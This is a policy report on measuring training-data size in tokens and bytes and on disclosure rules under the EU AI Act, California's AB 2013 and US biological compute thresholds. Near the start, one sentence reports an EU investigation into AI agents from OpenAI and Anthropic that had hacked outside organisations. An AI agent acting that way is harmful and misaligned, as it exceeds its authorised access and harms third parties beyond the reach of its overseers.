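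The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Articles 50 and 56 of the AI Act in July 2026 but none of the articles between them, so the rules on classification and designation stayed the same. The European Parliament notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any technical standards for general-purpose models.

In August, the Commission gained enforcement powers that include evaluating models and restricting access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If the Commission weighed such conduct under Annex XIII, the autonomy and tools in point (e) would be more relevant than the size of the training data.

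Searches of news coverage since June 2026 found no Commission decision designating a model and no delegated act changing the threshold. One website claims that the Commission designated three models in June 2026, but cites no source. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, so any designation should eventually appear there.

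## What a token count measures

If the European Commission designates a model partly because of the size of its dataset, it will need a figure for that size. Annex XIII suggests tokens as the unit. The number of tokens depends on the tokenizer (the program that splits the data into tokens), whether repeated data counts, and which kinds of data and stages of training the developer includes.

### The same text, different counts

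Developers usually build a tokeniser by training it on a sample of text. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, a program starts with single characters or bytes, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in the sample, and makes it a new token. It repeats this step until the vocabulary, the list of allowed tokens, reaches a chosen size, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words are split into several. Developers who use different samples or vocabulary sizes therefore get different token counts for the same text.

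Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, measured these differences for ten tokenisers, including those of the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Llama models. They took 50 samples from each of eight kinds of text and calculated the average number of characters per token. The highest and lowest averages differed by 20 to 50 per cent for most kinds of text, including essays, technical papers and code, and by 100 per cent for emojis and the digits of pi. Single words can vary even more. One tokeniser splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into four tokens and another into nine.

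Suppose that a developer has 38 trillion bytes of text, or 38 terabytes. The number of tokens is the number of bytes divided by the average bytes per token:

38 trillion / 4 = 9.5 trillion tokens

38 trillion / 3.6 ≈ 10.6 trillion tokens

A rule with a boundary at 10 trillion tokens would put the same files in different size bands depending on the tokeniser. The gap in this example is 11 per cent, which is smaller than the differences Roberts and colleagues measured.

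The kind of text matters more than the tokeniser. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), a paper on a tokeniser for Indian languages, gives bytes per token for several tokenisers. At those rates, 38 trillion bytes would come to the following numbers of tokens, in trillions:

| Tokeniser | English | Indic scripts | Computer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-30B | 7.6 | 19.9 | 11.8 |
| BrahmicTokenizer-131K | 7.7 | 20.8 | 11.2 |
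| Sarvam-1 | 9.0 | 17.3 | 14.4 |

A developer can also change its token count by switching tokenisers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it warned customers that the new tokeniser could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same input. One blogger's test, stas-in-ops' *opus 4.7* (2026), found increases of 31 per cent for English prose and 22 per cent for code, but no change for Russian, Arabic, Hindi or Chinese. A 31 per cent increase would raise the count for the same English text from 9.5 trillion tokens to 12.4 trillion. Outsiders can check such claims even when a company keeps its tokeniser private. Willison's *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* describes a tool that sends the same text to Anthropic's counting service for several models and compares the results.

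### Differences between languages

A text and its translation rarely have the same number of tokens, partly because developers train their tokenisers mostly on English. But counts also differ when each language has its own tokeniser. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenisers, each for one of 97 languages. Even among tokenisers with the same training method, vocabulary size and amount of training text, the counts for translations of the same sentences varied widely. Spaces are part of the reason, because most tokenisers cannot merge text across a space and some languages use more spaces than others. Tokenisers without this restriction had smaller differences between languages.

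A byte count doesn't depend on the tokeniser, but it still depends on the language. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Greek or Cyrillic letter two, and a Chinese or Georgian character three. *A Bit of a Problem* (Arnett, Chang and Bergen, 2024) used translated texts to compare 1,155 languages. Burmese took 5.1 times as many bytes as English for the same content, and a gigabyte of Georgian held about as much as 230 megabytes of English. In the EU, a byte count would tend to make a Greek or Bulgarian dataset look larger than an English one with the same content.

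The number of bytes in a text also depends on the encoding, so a law that counted bytes would have to name one. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) proposes an alternative to UTF-8 for tokenisers. On the same test sentences, Georgian averages 385 units per sentence in UTF-8 and 264 in the proposed encoding, and simplified Chinese averages 119 and 81.

### Repeated data

The dataset of model G, the example with 164 epochs in the European Commission's guidelines, can be counted as 61 billion unique tokens or about 10 trillion training tokens. Model A's dataset had 3.3 trillion training tokens, so model G's is about three times as large by training tokens but could be as little as one fifty-fourth of the size by unique tokens. The wording of Annex XIII favours the smaller figure, but if the criterion is meant to indicate how much a model could have learned, the best figure is somewhere between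 the two.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) examines how useful repeated data is, based on training more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. One comparison used two models with 8.7 billion parameters, each trained on about 178 billion tokens. One was trained on 178 billion different tokens once, and the other on 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's loss was only 0.5 per cent higher. After about 16 passes through the same data, further repetition added very little.

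They summarised their results in a formula for effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would have been equally useful:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats (epochs minus one) and R* is a constant of about 15. For model G, R is 163, so the exponential term is almost zero and the result is about 16 times its 61 billion unique tokens. That is just under 1 trillion tokens, or a tenth of its training tokens. This estimate is probably too high, because Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that the formula underestimates the loss of models that get worse partway through training, as some did with 44 epochs.

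Later experiments suggest that how much a model gains from repeated tokens, compared with fresh ones, depends on how it is trained. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million unique tokens. With standard settings, too many epochs made the models worse, because they fitted the training text too closely. Kim and colleagues largely solved this with up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, and improved the results further by combining the predictions of several models. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best one. On that estimate, a developer with enough compute can get the same results from 200 million tokens as the standard method would get from about a billion.

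The type of model also makes a difference. An ordinary language model predicts the next token, while a diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained both types on 96 billion tokens in total, of which between 0.5 billion and 96 billion were unique. A diffusion model with 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an ordinary model with 1.5 billion. They also trained a diffusion model to write computer code on 10 billion tokens repeated about 150 times, nearly as much repetition as in model G. They report that it matched leading ordinary models trained on trillions of unique tokens.

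Researchers disagree about the cause. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the advantage to randomly hiding tokens and reports that ordinary models can do as well with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the model during training) and weight decay. Ni and colleagues found that added noise helped ordinary models but did not close the gap. In both explanations, the value of a repeated token depends on the training method, which a regulator can't determine from a token count.

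The most detailed measurements come from Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared them with models of the same size trained once on fresh data. In the second epoch, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. They also estimated how many epochs it takes before repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones:

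epochs ≈ 2.7 × (D/P)^0.24

D is the number of training tokens and P is the number of parameters. The formula gives four or five epochs for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and about ten for models with 300. It also gives about ten for a model with as many parameters and unique tokens as model G, assuming the formula holds for a model seven times larger than any used to fit it.

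Chai and Xiong then kept both counts the same and changed the order of the data. They trained some models on one block of data several times before moving on to the next, instead of going through the whole dataset each time. This raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, a large effect in an experiment that could detect differences of 0.002. Reporting both unique and training tokens would not reveal the order of the data.

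The symbol D can also mean either count. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses D for unique tokens and T for training tokens, whereas the Commission uses D for training tokens in C ≈ 6 × P × D. Anyone who put the 61 billion into the Commission's formula would underestimate model G's compute by a factor of 164.

### Images, sound and biological sequences

Image tokenisers often cut each image into square patches. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 4,096 tokens with patches 16 pixels wide, and 1,024 tokens with patches 32 pixels wide. A video is a series of images, so its token count also depends on how many frames per second the developer keeps.

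The differences are even larger for sound. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute contains 9,000 words, or about 12,600 tokens as a transcript at 1.4 tokens per word. An audio tokeniser that produces 50 tokens per second would produce 180,000 tokens from the same recording. If it used eight tokens for each fiftieth of a second to capture more detail, the total would be 1.44 million.

A developer can treat each DNA letter as one token or group several letters into one. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, so it contains that many tokens at one letter each, or about 520 million at six letters each. Protein models usually use one token per amino acid, so their counts are easier to compare with each other.

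Adding up tokens of different kinds makes sense for estimating training compute, because a given model needs about the same number of operations for each token, whatever it represents. But the sum has little meaning as a measure of dataset size. A DNA letter has four possible values and can carry at most 2 bits, while a text token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to about 17. The sum also depends heavily on how finely the developer divides the data into tokens. A dataset with 1 trillion text tokens and a million hours of speech would come to 1.18 trillion tokens with the simpler audio tokeniser above and 2.44 trillion with the more detailed one.

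Developers may not publish a token count for some models. The Commission estimated the compute of its image generator, model B, from chip hours and gave no figure for the model's data.

### Stages of training

Developers train a modern language model in several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict tokens in a very large dataset. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of selected examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and a program or another model scores its attempts. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on an open model with 16 billion parameters, lists six stages, including a "mid-training" stage and a long-text stage between pre-training and fine-tuning.

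The dataset in reinforcement learning is hard to define. Suppose a developer has 100,000 maths problems of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total. If the model writes 64 attempts at each problem, with 5,000 tokens per attempt, it produces 32 billion tokens. The model then learns from 3,200 times as many tokens as the developer collected.

Repetition can also have a different value after pre-training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, when fine-tuning on long worked solutions with the same compute, several passes through fewer examples could give better results than one pass through more examples. The dataset with more unique tokens would then be the worse choice.

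The European Commission uses training compute, not a token count, to decide whether a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties. According to its *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the number of parameters stays the same, that corresponds to a third of the original training tokens. For a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, the company would need more than 12 trillion, so ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the threshold.

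### Synthetic data and discarded samples

The gap between data produced and data used is widest for synthetic data. A developer may have a model write many solutions to a problem and keep only the best. The number of tokens in the final dataset is then a poor measure of the work that went into producing it.

The compute spent generating private synthetic data counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold for presuming systemic risk, and the European Commission includes the compute spent on discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for generating all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the best 10.

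Generating training data with a model can add a great deal of compute. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to write 10 trillion tokens, which is a fifth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If the developer keeps 1 trillion of those tokens, training a model of the same size on them once takes only 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Most of the total compute then goes into generating the 9 trillion discarded tokens, which don't count toward the size of the dataset.

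The Commission's exceptions give some odd results. Compute used in a synthetic data experiment does not count if the experiment fails and the developer discards the results, even though compute used to generate rejected samples in a successful experiment does. The Commission also excludes compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. Read literally, this exception would apply even if the developer generated the data itself and then released it. The Commission also excludes compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, where another model learns from the parent's outputs.

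### Token counts that developers have disclosed

The Commission published training-token counts for several unnamed language models in July 2025. Besides models A, C and G, these include model F, trained on 12 trillion tokens, model D on 18 trillion and model E on 36 trillion. All are small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters.

In 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek said it had pre-trained both of its V4 models on "more than 32T" tokens. *Data Story* (2026), by the data services company Kili Technology, gives 33 trillion for V4-Pro and 32 trillion for V4-Flash, compared with 14.8 trillion for the earlier V3. DeepSeek's figure covers only pre-training. The company then trained separate specialist models with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and distilled them into a single model.

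For V4-Pro, the words "more than" could matter. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion for each token. Using the smaller number in the Commission's formula gives a rough estimate for pre-training:

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^13) ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate is 6 per cent below the threshold for the presumption of systemic risk, and training on slightly more than 34 trillion tokens would put the model above it. The estimate leaves out the later training stages, any private synthetic data and the computation needed to relate tokens to each other in long contexts, so the true total may well be above the threshold.

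### How a regulator could define the unit

One solution is to count everyone's data with the same reference tokeniser. Roberts and colleagues did something similar when they converted different models' limits into Llama 3 tokens to compare how much text each model can handle at once. They describe their choice of tokeniser as arbitrary, but for a legal threshold, using the same one matters more than which one it is. A developer could run the reference tokeniser on a random sample of its data and scale up the result, instead of processing all the data again.

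Any reference tokeniser would still favour some languages. According to *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026), a newer OpenAI tokeniser treats scripts more evenly than its predecessors, so a regulator could reduce this problem by choosing a recent one. The regulator would then have to keep the same version for years or accept that each update changes what its threshold means.

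Bytes are simpler, since computers already record the size of every file. The rule would have to specify uncompressed text in UTF-8 and a way of removing web-page code and other formatting. It could also adjust for language with the conversion tool that Arnett, Chang and Bergen released, though the evidence for this adjustment is weak. Adjusted sizes predicted how well models performed in different languages slightly better than unadjusted ones, but the improvement could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). Bytes would not work across different kinds of data, because the size of an image or audio file depends mostly on how compressed it is.

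Neither unit accounts for repetition. To measure it, a regulator would have to ask for separate counts of unique tokens and training tokens, for each training stage and each kind of data. It would also need a rule on duplicates, since a dataset that contains the same web page 50 times has fewer unique tokens than a simple count suggests.

The most practical rule for text would probably measure unique data in bytes and training in tokens. Developers would also name their tokeniser and give its average bytes per token. The developer in the earlier example would report 38 trillion bytes of unique text, one epoch and 9.5 trillion training tokens at an average of 4 bytes each. A competitor with the same files and a different tokeniser would report 10.6 trillion training tokens but the same 38 trillion bytes.

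## Rules that require the size of training data to be disclosed

The EU AI Act and a California law, Assembly Bill 2013, both require developers to disclose the size of their training data. Neither sets a size threshold, so a developer with 30 trillion tokens has the same disclosure duties as one with 30 billion. Developers publish only broad bands in the EU and general ranges in California, but EU authorities can ask for an actual number in confidence.

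### The EU's public summary

For the public summary that Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires, developers of general-purpose models have to follow the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). For each kind of data, the developer ticks one of three size bands, which meet at these boundaries:

| Kind of data | Boundary between lowest and middle band | Boundary between middle and highest band |
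|---|---|---|
| Text | 1 billion tokens | 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | 1 million images | 1 billion images |
| Audio | 10,000 hours | 1 million hours |
| Video | 10,000 hours | 1 million hours |

The upper limit of the middle band for text is 10,000 times the lower limit. The 22.9 billion tokens that Kaplan and colleagues collected in 2020 fall into the same band as a dataset 400 times as large.

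For any other kind of data, the developer gives an approximate size and names the unit. If DNA counts as "other", a developer that trained a general-purpose model partly on DNA would have to publish a more precise figure for the DNA than for the text.

On the form, developers give the estimated size of the data after pre-processing and before training, so web pages they filtered out don't count. Extra epochs presumably don't count either, since the repetition happens during training. On that reading, model G, the Commission's example with 164 epochs, belongs in the middle band because it has 61 billion unique tokens. If repetitions are counted, it has about 10 trillion training tokens, right at the edge of the highest band. Developers may leave out datasets that keep changing. They also don't have to disclose their tokeniser, although the choice of tokeniser can put a dataset in a different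 band.

The total covers every stage of training and every source, so human writing and synthetic text go into the same figure. But a separate summary for a fine-tuned version of a model needs to cover only the fine-tuning data, with a link to the original model's summary. The fine-tuned version could therefore be in the lowest band even if the developer trained the original on 30 trillion tokens.

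### Why the bands are so broad

The first plan was more demanding. In January 2025, the AI Office (2025) presented an outline of the form that called for the number of tokens or bytes of text. In the same presentation, the office promised to protect trade secrets by disclosing "the ingredients but not the secret recipe".

Recital 107 of the Act requires the form to take account of trade secrets. The European Commission therefore asks for specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights, and keeps the exact mix of data sources confidential. This is a reasonable way to decide what to tell copyright holders. A list of scraped websites might help a novelist who suspects that a developer copied her books, but the total number of tokens would not. The Commission also meant the summary to help researchers study a model's limitations, and the size of the dataset matters more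 to them.

The Commission's legal support for the bands looks unfinished. In the text dated 24 July 2025, the footnote to the sentence about "three very broad ranges" reads "Ref to ECJ case-law aligned with this approach", without naming a case from the European Court of Justice.

Size also determines how much a developer must reveal about its sources. For each type of data, the developer must name every public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data it used. If it scraped data itself, it must list the top 10 per cent of domain names by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

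### What companies have filed

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on the EU market. OpenAI ticked the highest size band for text, images, audio and video.

The figures for audio and video are hard to interpret because OpenAI adds that transcripts represent some of this material. An hour of speech is about 12,600 tokens, so transcripts of a million hours would come to about 12.6 billion tokens, or 0.13 per cent of 10 trillion. A developer could therefore reach the highest audio band with recordings whose transcripts made up a tiny part of what the model processed.

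OpenAI's answers about sources give little detail. It used public datasets of text, images, audio and video, but the only large one it names is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and it mentions only text from it. If the list is complete, no public image dataset made up more than 3 per cent of the public image data, so OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them. The same goes for audio and video. That is possible, but the list may also be incomplete. Where the form asks for domain names, OpenAI describes types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources.

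In *EU AI Act*, Maynard compares filings from Google, Meta and Microsoft. In his dataset, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark are in the highest band for text, and Microsoft's Phi-4 models are in the middle band. He converts the bands into ranks from 1 to 3 and warns users not to add them up, since a rank of 3 doesn't mean three times as much data as a rank of 1.

Many of these documents came late. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published only brief descriptions that fell far short of the template. Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, but version 1 of its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family dates from 2 July 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) followed on 29 July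 and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) on 30 July, three days before the AI Office gained the power to impose fines.

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin have been checking the public summaries of training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out a framework for judging them. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had assessed 39 summaries and found 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). The lab had found 80 summaries by the time it published *GPAI Training Transparency*, which also cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office was investigating compliance.

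One of the lab's complaints is about single documents that cover a whole family of models. Google, for example, filed one document for the Gemma 4 family, which includes Gemma 4 12B and Gemma 4 26B A4B. A size band for the family doesn't show whether the developer trained each model on the same amount of data.

### What a band reveals

Suppose that a developer ticks "more than 10 trillion tokens" for a dense model with 100 billion parameters. If it used every token at least once, the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D gives a minimum for the training compute:

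C > 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

The band has no upper limit. The model's compute would pass 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for presuming systemic risk, at about 16.7 trillion tokens and reach 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 36 trillion. A reader can therefore tell that the model is far above 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model, but not whether the presumption of systemic risk applies. The band would be enough to answer that question only for dense models with more than about 167 billion parameters. Developers of closed models often keep the number of parameters secret, in which case the reader cannot calculate even the minimum compute.

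The middle band doesn't show that a model is below the threshold either. Training the same 100-billion-parameter model on one pass through the data would take between 6 × 10^20 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, but two passes through just under 10 trillion tokens would take almost 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

The bands also do not separate large models from small ones. Four small language models in the Commission's guidelines were trained on between 12 and 36 trillion tokens. Unless those totals include a lot of repetition, all four belong in the highest band. One of them, model C, has only 0.6 billion parameters but would be in the same band as GPT-6 Astra. The Commission published these examples six days before the template, so it had evidence that even small models could exceed its top boundary.

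A band can still reveal a surprising claim. If a developer put a leading model in the lowest band for text, other researchers would want to know how the developer had trained it on so little data. But as more developers pass 10 trillion tokens, the highest band will become less informative.

### The confidential documentation

EU regulators do not have to rely on the bands. Under Article 53(1)(a), the AI Office and national authorities can request a developer's technical documentation, which they must keep confidential, and Annex XI lists its contents. For the data used in training, testing and validation, the developer must describe:

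- the type and provenance of the data
- how it obtained, selected and curated the data, for instance by cleaning or filtering
- the number of data points, their scope and their main characteristics
- its measures to detect unsuitable sources and identifiable biases

The annex requires this information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". It does not define "data point" or specify how exact the number must be.

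The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code from July 2025, includes a model documentation form that partly specifies how to report dataset size. Developers who use the form define their unit, such as tokens, documents or hours of video, and give the number of data points to one or two significant figures. OpenAI says it has signed the code.

Even one significant figure is far more informative than the public band. A developer that reports 3 × 10^13 tokens has between 25 and 35 trillion. For a dense model with 100 billion parameters trained for a single epoch, training compute is therefore between 1.5 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, both above the threshold for systemic risk.

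Annex XII of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model to tell companies that build the model into their own products about the type, provenance and curation of the data. The annex does not mention the number of data points.

For open-source models exempt from the documentation duty, the band in the public summary may be the only information about dataset size that the Act requires. Some open developers publish much more precise figures, as DeepSeek did with "more than 32T" tokens for its V4 models.

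### California's general ranges

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. It covers systems made publicly available to Californians since the start of 2022. Under section 3111 of the California Civil Code, the summary must include the number of data points, "which may be in general ranges", with estimates for datasets that keep changing.

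*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) counts 12 required topics and notes that the law has no general exemption for small companies or for models that anyone can download. The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that the law may also apply to companies that materially modify someone else's model. A small firm that fine-tunes a chatbot on its customers' emails and offers it to the public might therefore have to publish a size range for its dataset, even if the dataset is small.

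The law lets the developer decide how wide the ranges are and what counts as a "data point". A collection of a million documents with a thousand tokens each could be reported as a million data points or a billion, depending on whether the developer counts documents or tokens.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* shows how little a disclosure rule can require. OpenAI gives a single size for all its systems, "trillions of tokens of textual, image, audio, and audiovisual content". This figure combines kinds of data whose tokens are not comparable, and it does not show how much data was used to train any one model. Despite its faults, the EU form required OpenAI to give a separate size band for each kind of data used to train GPT-6 Astra.

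PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and generalised. Goodwin expected many other developers to copy them. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) has separate headings for topics in the law, such as the sources and purpose of its datasets. Under the heading on sources, the company says only that it uses publicly accessible, licensed and proprietary datasets, some of them synthetic.

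AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. According to Popular AI, California would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law and could act against a developer whose summary is inadequate.

### xAI's court challenge

Elon Musk's xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the state's training data law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's argument that datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company published a short disclosure the next day, but argued that full compliance would reveal more.

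It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the case. Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request in March 2026. PPC Land (2026) describes in detail how he dealt with the three constitutional claims.

The company's first argument was that forced disclosure takes its property without compensation. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but he found the company's claims too general. It had not alleged, for example, that its datasets were unique, or meaningfully larger or smaller than its competitors'. This is a serious gap in any argument for keeping size secret, because a competitor would learn very little from a figure much like everyone else's.

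xAI also claimed that the law is too vague because it defines neither "dataset" nor "data point". Bernal replied that the company had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without trouble. This reply is less convincing for "data point", which could mean a token, a document or an image.

xAI's free speech claim came closest to succeeding. xAI argued for strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law was closely fitted to a compelling interest. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare products, so he applied an intermediate test. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but success must be likely for a court to grant an injunction.

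The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remained in effect.

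The appeal concerns only the injunction, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company on free speech could threaten other disclosure laws, including New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53.

### The case for finer figures

Supporters of AB 2013 argue mainly for disclosure of what is in the data. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports a brief by researchers and two advocacy groups, who say that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and benchmark contamination (training a model on the questions used to test it). One of the groups, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical and biological weapons,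 and that without disclosure, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has removed it.

More precise token counts would let outsiders estimate training compute, check whether a developer should have notified the Commission, and see whether a model improved because of more data or for some other reason. They would not solve any of the problems described above. For example, a reported figure of 31.4 trillion tokens would not show whether the developer had trained on the test questions.

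Developers reply that disclosing details of their training data helps their competitors. According to Popular AI, xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. That is plausible for a list of sources, and perhaps for a breakdown of how much came from each. It is much less convincing for a single total, because a rival could not learn from it where to find the data or how to filter it.

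The Commission could meet both concerns by splitting the highest band for text at each doubling, into 10 to 20 trillion tokens, 20 to 40 trillion and so on. Much narrower bands would add little information, since tokenisers commonly differ by 20 to 50 per cent on the same text. A dense model with 100 billion parameters, trained for one epoch on 20 to 40 trillion tokens, would take between 1.2 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Readers could see that it was above the threshold for systemic risk, and the developer would not have to name another source.

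## The lower US thresholds for biological sequence data

The disclosure rules in the EU and California apply equally to a trillion tokens of novels and a trillion tokens of virus genomes. Two US rules have treated biological data more strictly, each setting a lower training compute threshold for models that use "primarily biological sequence data" than for AI models in general.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Treasury Department's outbound investment rule, in force since 2 January 2025, restricts American investment in Chinese developers.

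| | Executive Order 14110 | Treasury's investment rule |
|---|---|---|
| General threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Threshold for primarily biological data | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Ratio between the two | 1,000 | 10 |
| Who has the duty | The developer | The American investor |
| Consequence | Reports to the government | A ban on the investment |

Both rules count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't get under a threshold by training with whole-number arithmetic.

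### The reporting duty

Section 4.2(a) of the order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to report:

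- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how they protected those
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous capabilities

Section 3(k) defined a dual-use foundation model as one that was trained on broad data, generally used self-supervision, had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or be easily modified to do so. The first example was a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

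Developers could not easily apply a definition like that to an unfinished model. Section 4.2(b) therefore directed the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date. Until it did so, the reporting duty applied to "any model" trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data.

The interim thresholds don't fit the definition of a dual-use foundation model well. A model trained only on protein sequences does not have broad training data, is unlikely to work across a wide range of contexts and may have only a few billion parameters. It makes more sense to read "any model" as temporarily replacing the definition, because on a strict reading the developer of such a model had nothing to report and the biological threshold covered almost nothing. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the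 Context of the AI Directives*, a 2024 study of nearly a hundred biological sequence models, also uses the broader reading.

### Why the threshold was a thousand times lower

The order gives no reason for either number, but Section 4.4 shows what worried the White House. It called for an evaluation of how people could misuse AI to produce weapons ("with a particular focus on biological weapons"), a study of generative models trained on biological data, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

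There was also a practical reason to set a separate threshold, which is that biological models were small. The largest that Epoch AI found was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap. It has 100 billion parameters and had processed 1 trillion protein tokens by the middle of 2023:

6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

xTrimoPGLM-100B used about as much training compute as GPT-3, a language model from three years earlier, and less than a hundredth of the general threshold of 10^26. Under that threshold alone, no biological model would have come close to requiring a report. With the threshold at 10^23, xTrimoPGLM-100B was at six times the limit, and more than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of it. Epoch estimated that the compute used for biological models was growing eight- to tenfold a year, so the lower threshold looked likely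 to cover the next generation.

All of a biological model's training compute also goes to biology. If biological sequences made up a thousandth of the tokens used to train a general model at 10^26 FLOP, 10^23 FLOP would go to them, which equals the lower threshold. The thousandfold difference between the thresholds is therefore less arbitrary than it looks, although nothing in the order suggests that its drafters made this calculation.

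The biological threshold would probably not have lasted even without the revocation. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed permanent reporting conditions that kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold for training runs but left out the lower one for biological data. The department had not adopted the proposal when Trump revoked the order.

### Treasury's choice of numbers

Treasury issued its rule under Executive Order 14105 of August 2023, so the revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not affect it. The rule covers investment in companies from China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that work on certain semiconductors, quantum technologies and AI systems. The concern is partly that American investors bring prestige, management help and contacts as well as money.

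The US Treasury Department (2024) proposed several possible thresholds for public comment. It would ban deals above one threshold and require investors to notify the department of deals above another.

| Threshold | Options in the proposal (FLOP) | Final rule (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, AI systems in general | 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Ban, primarily biological data | 10^23 or 10^24 | 10^24 |
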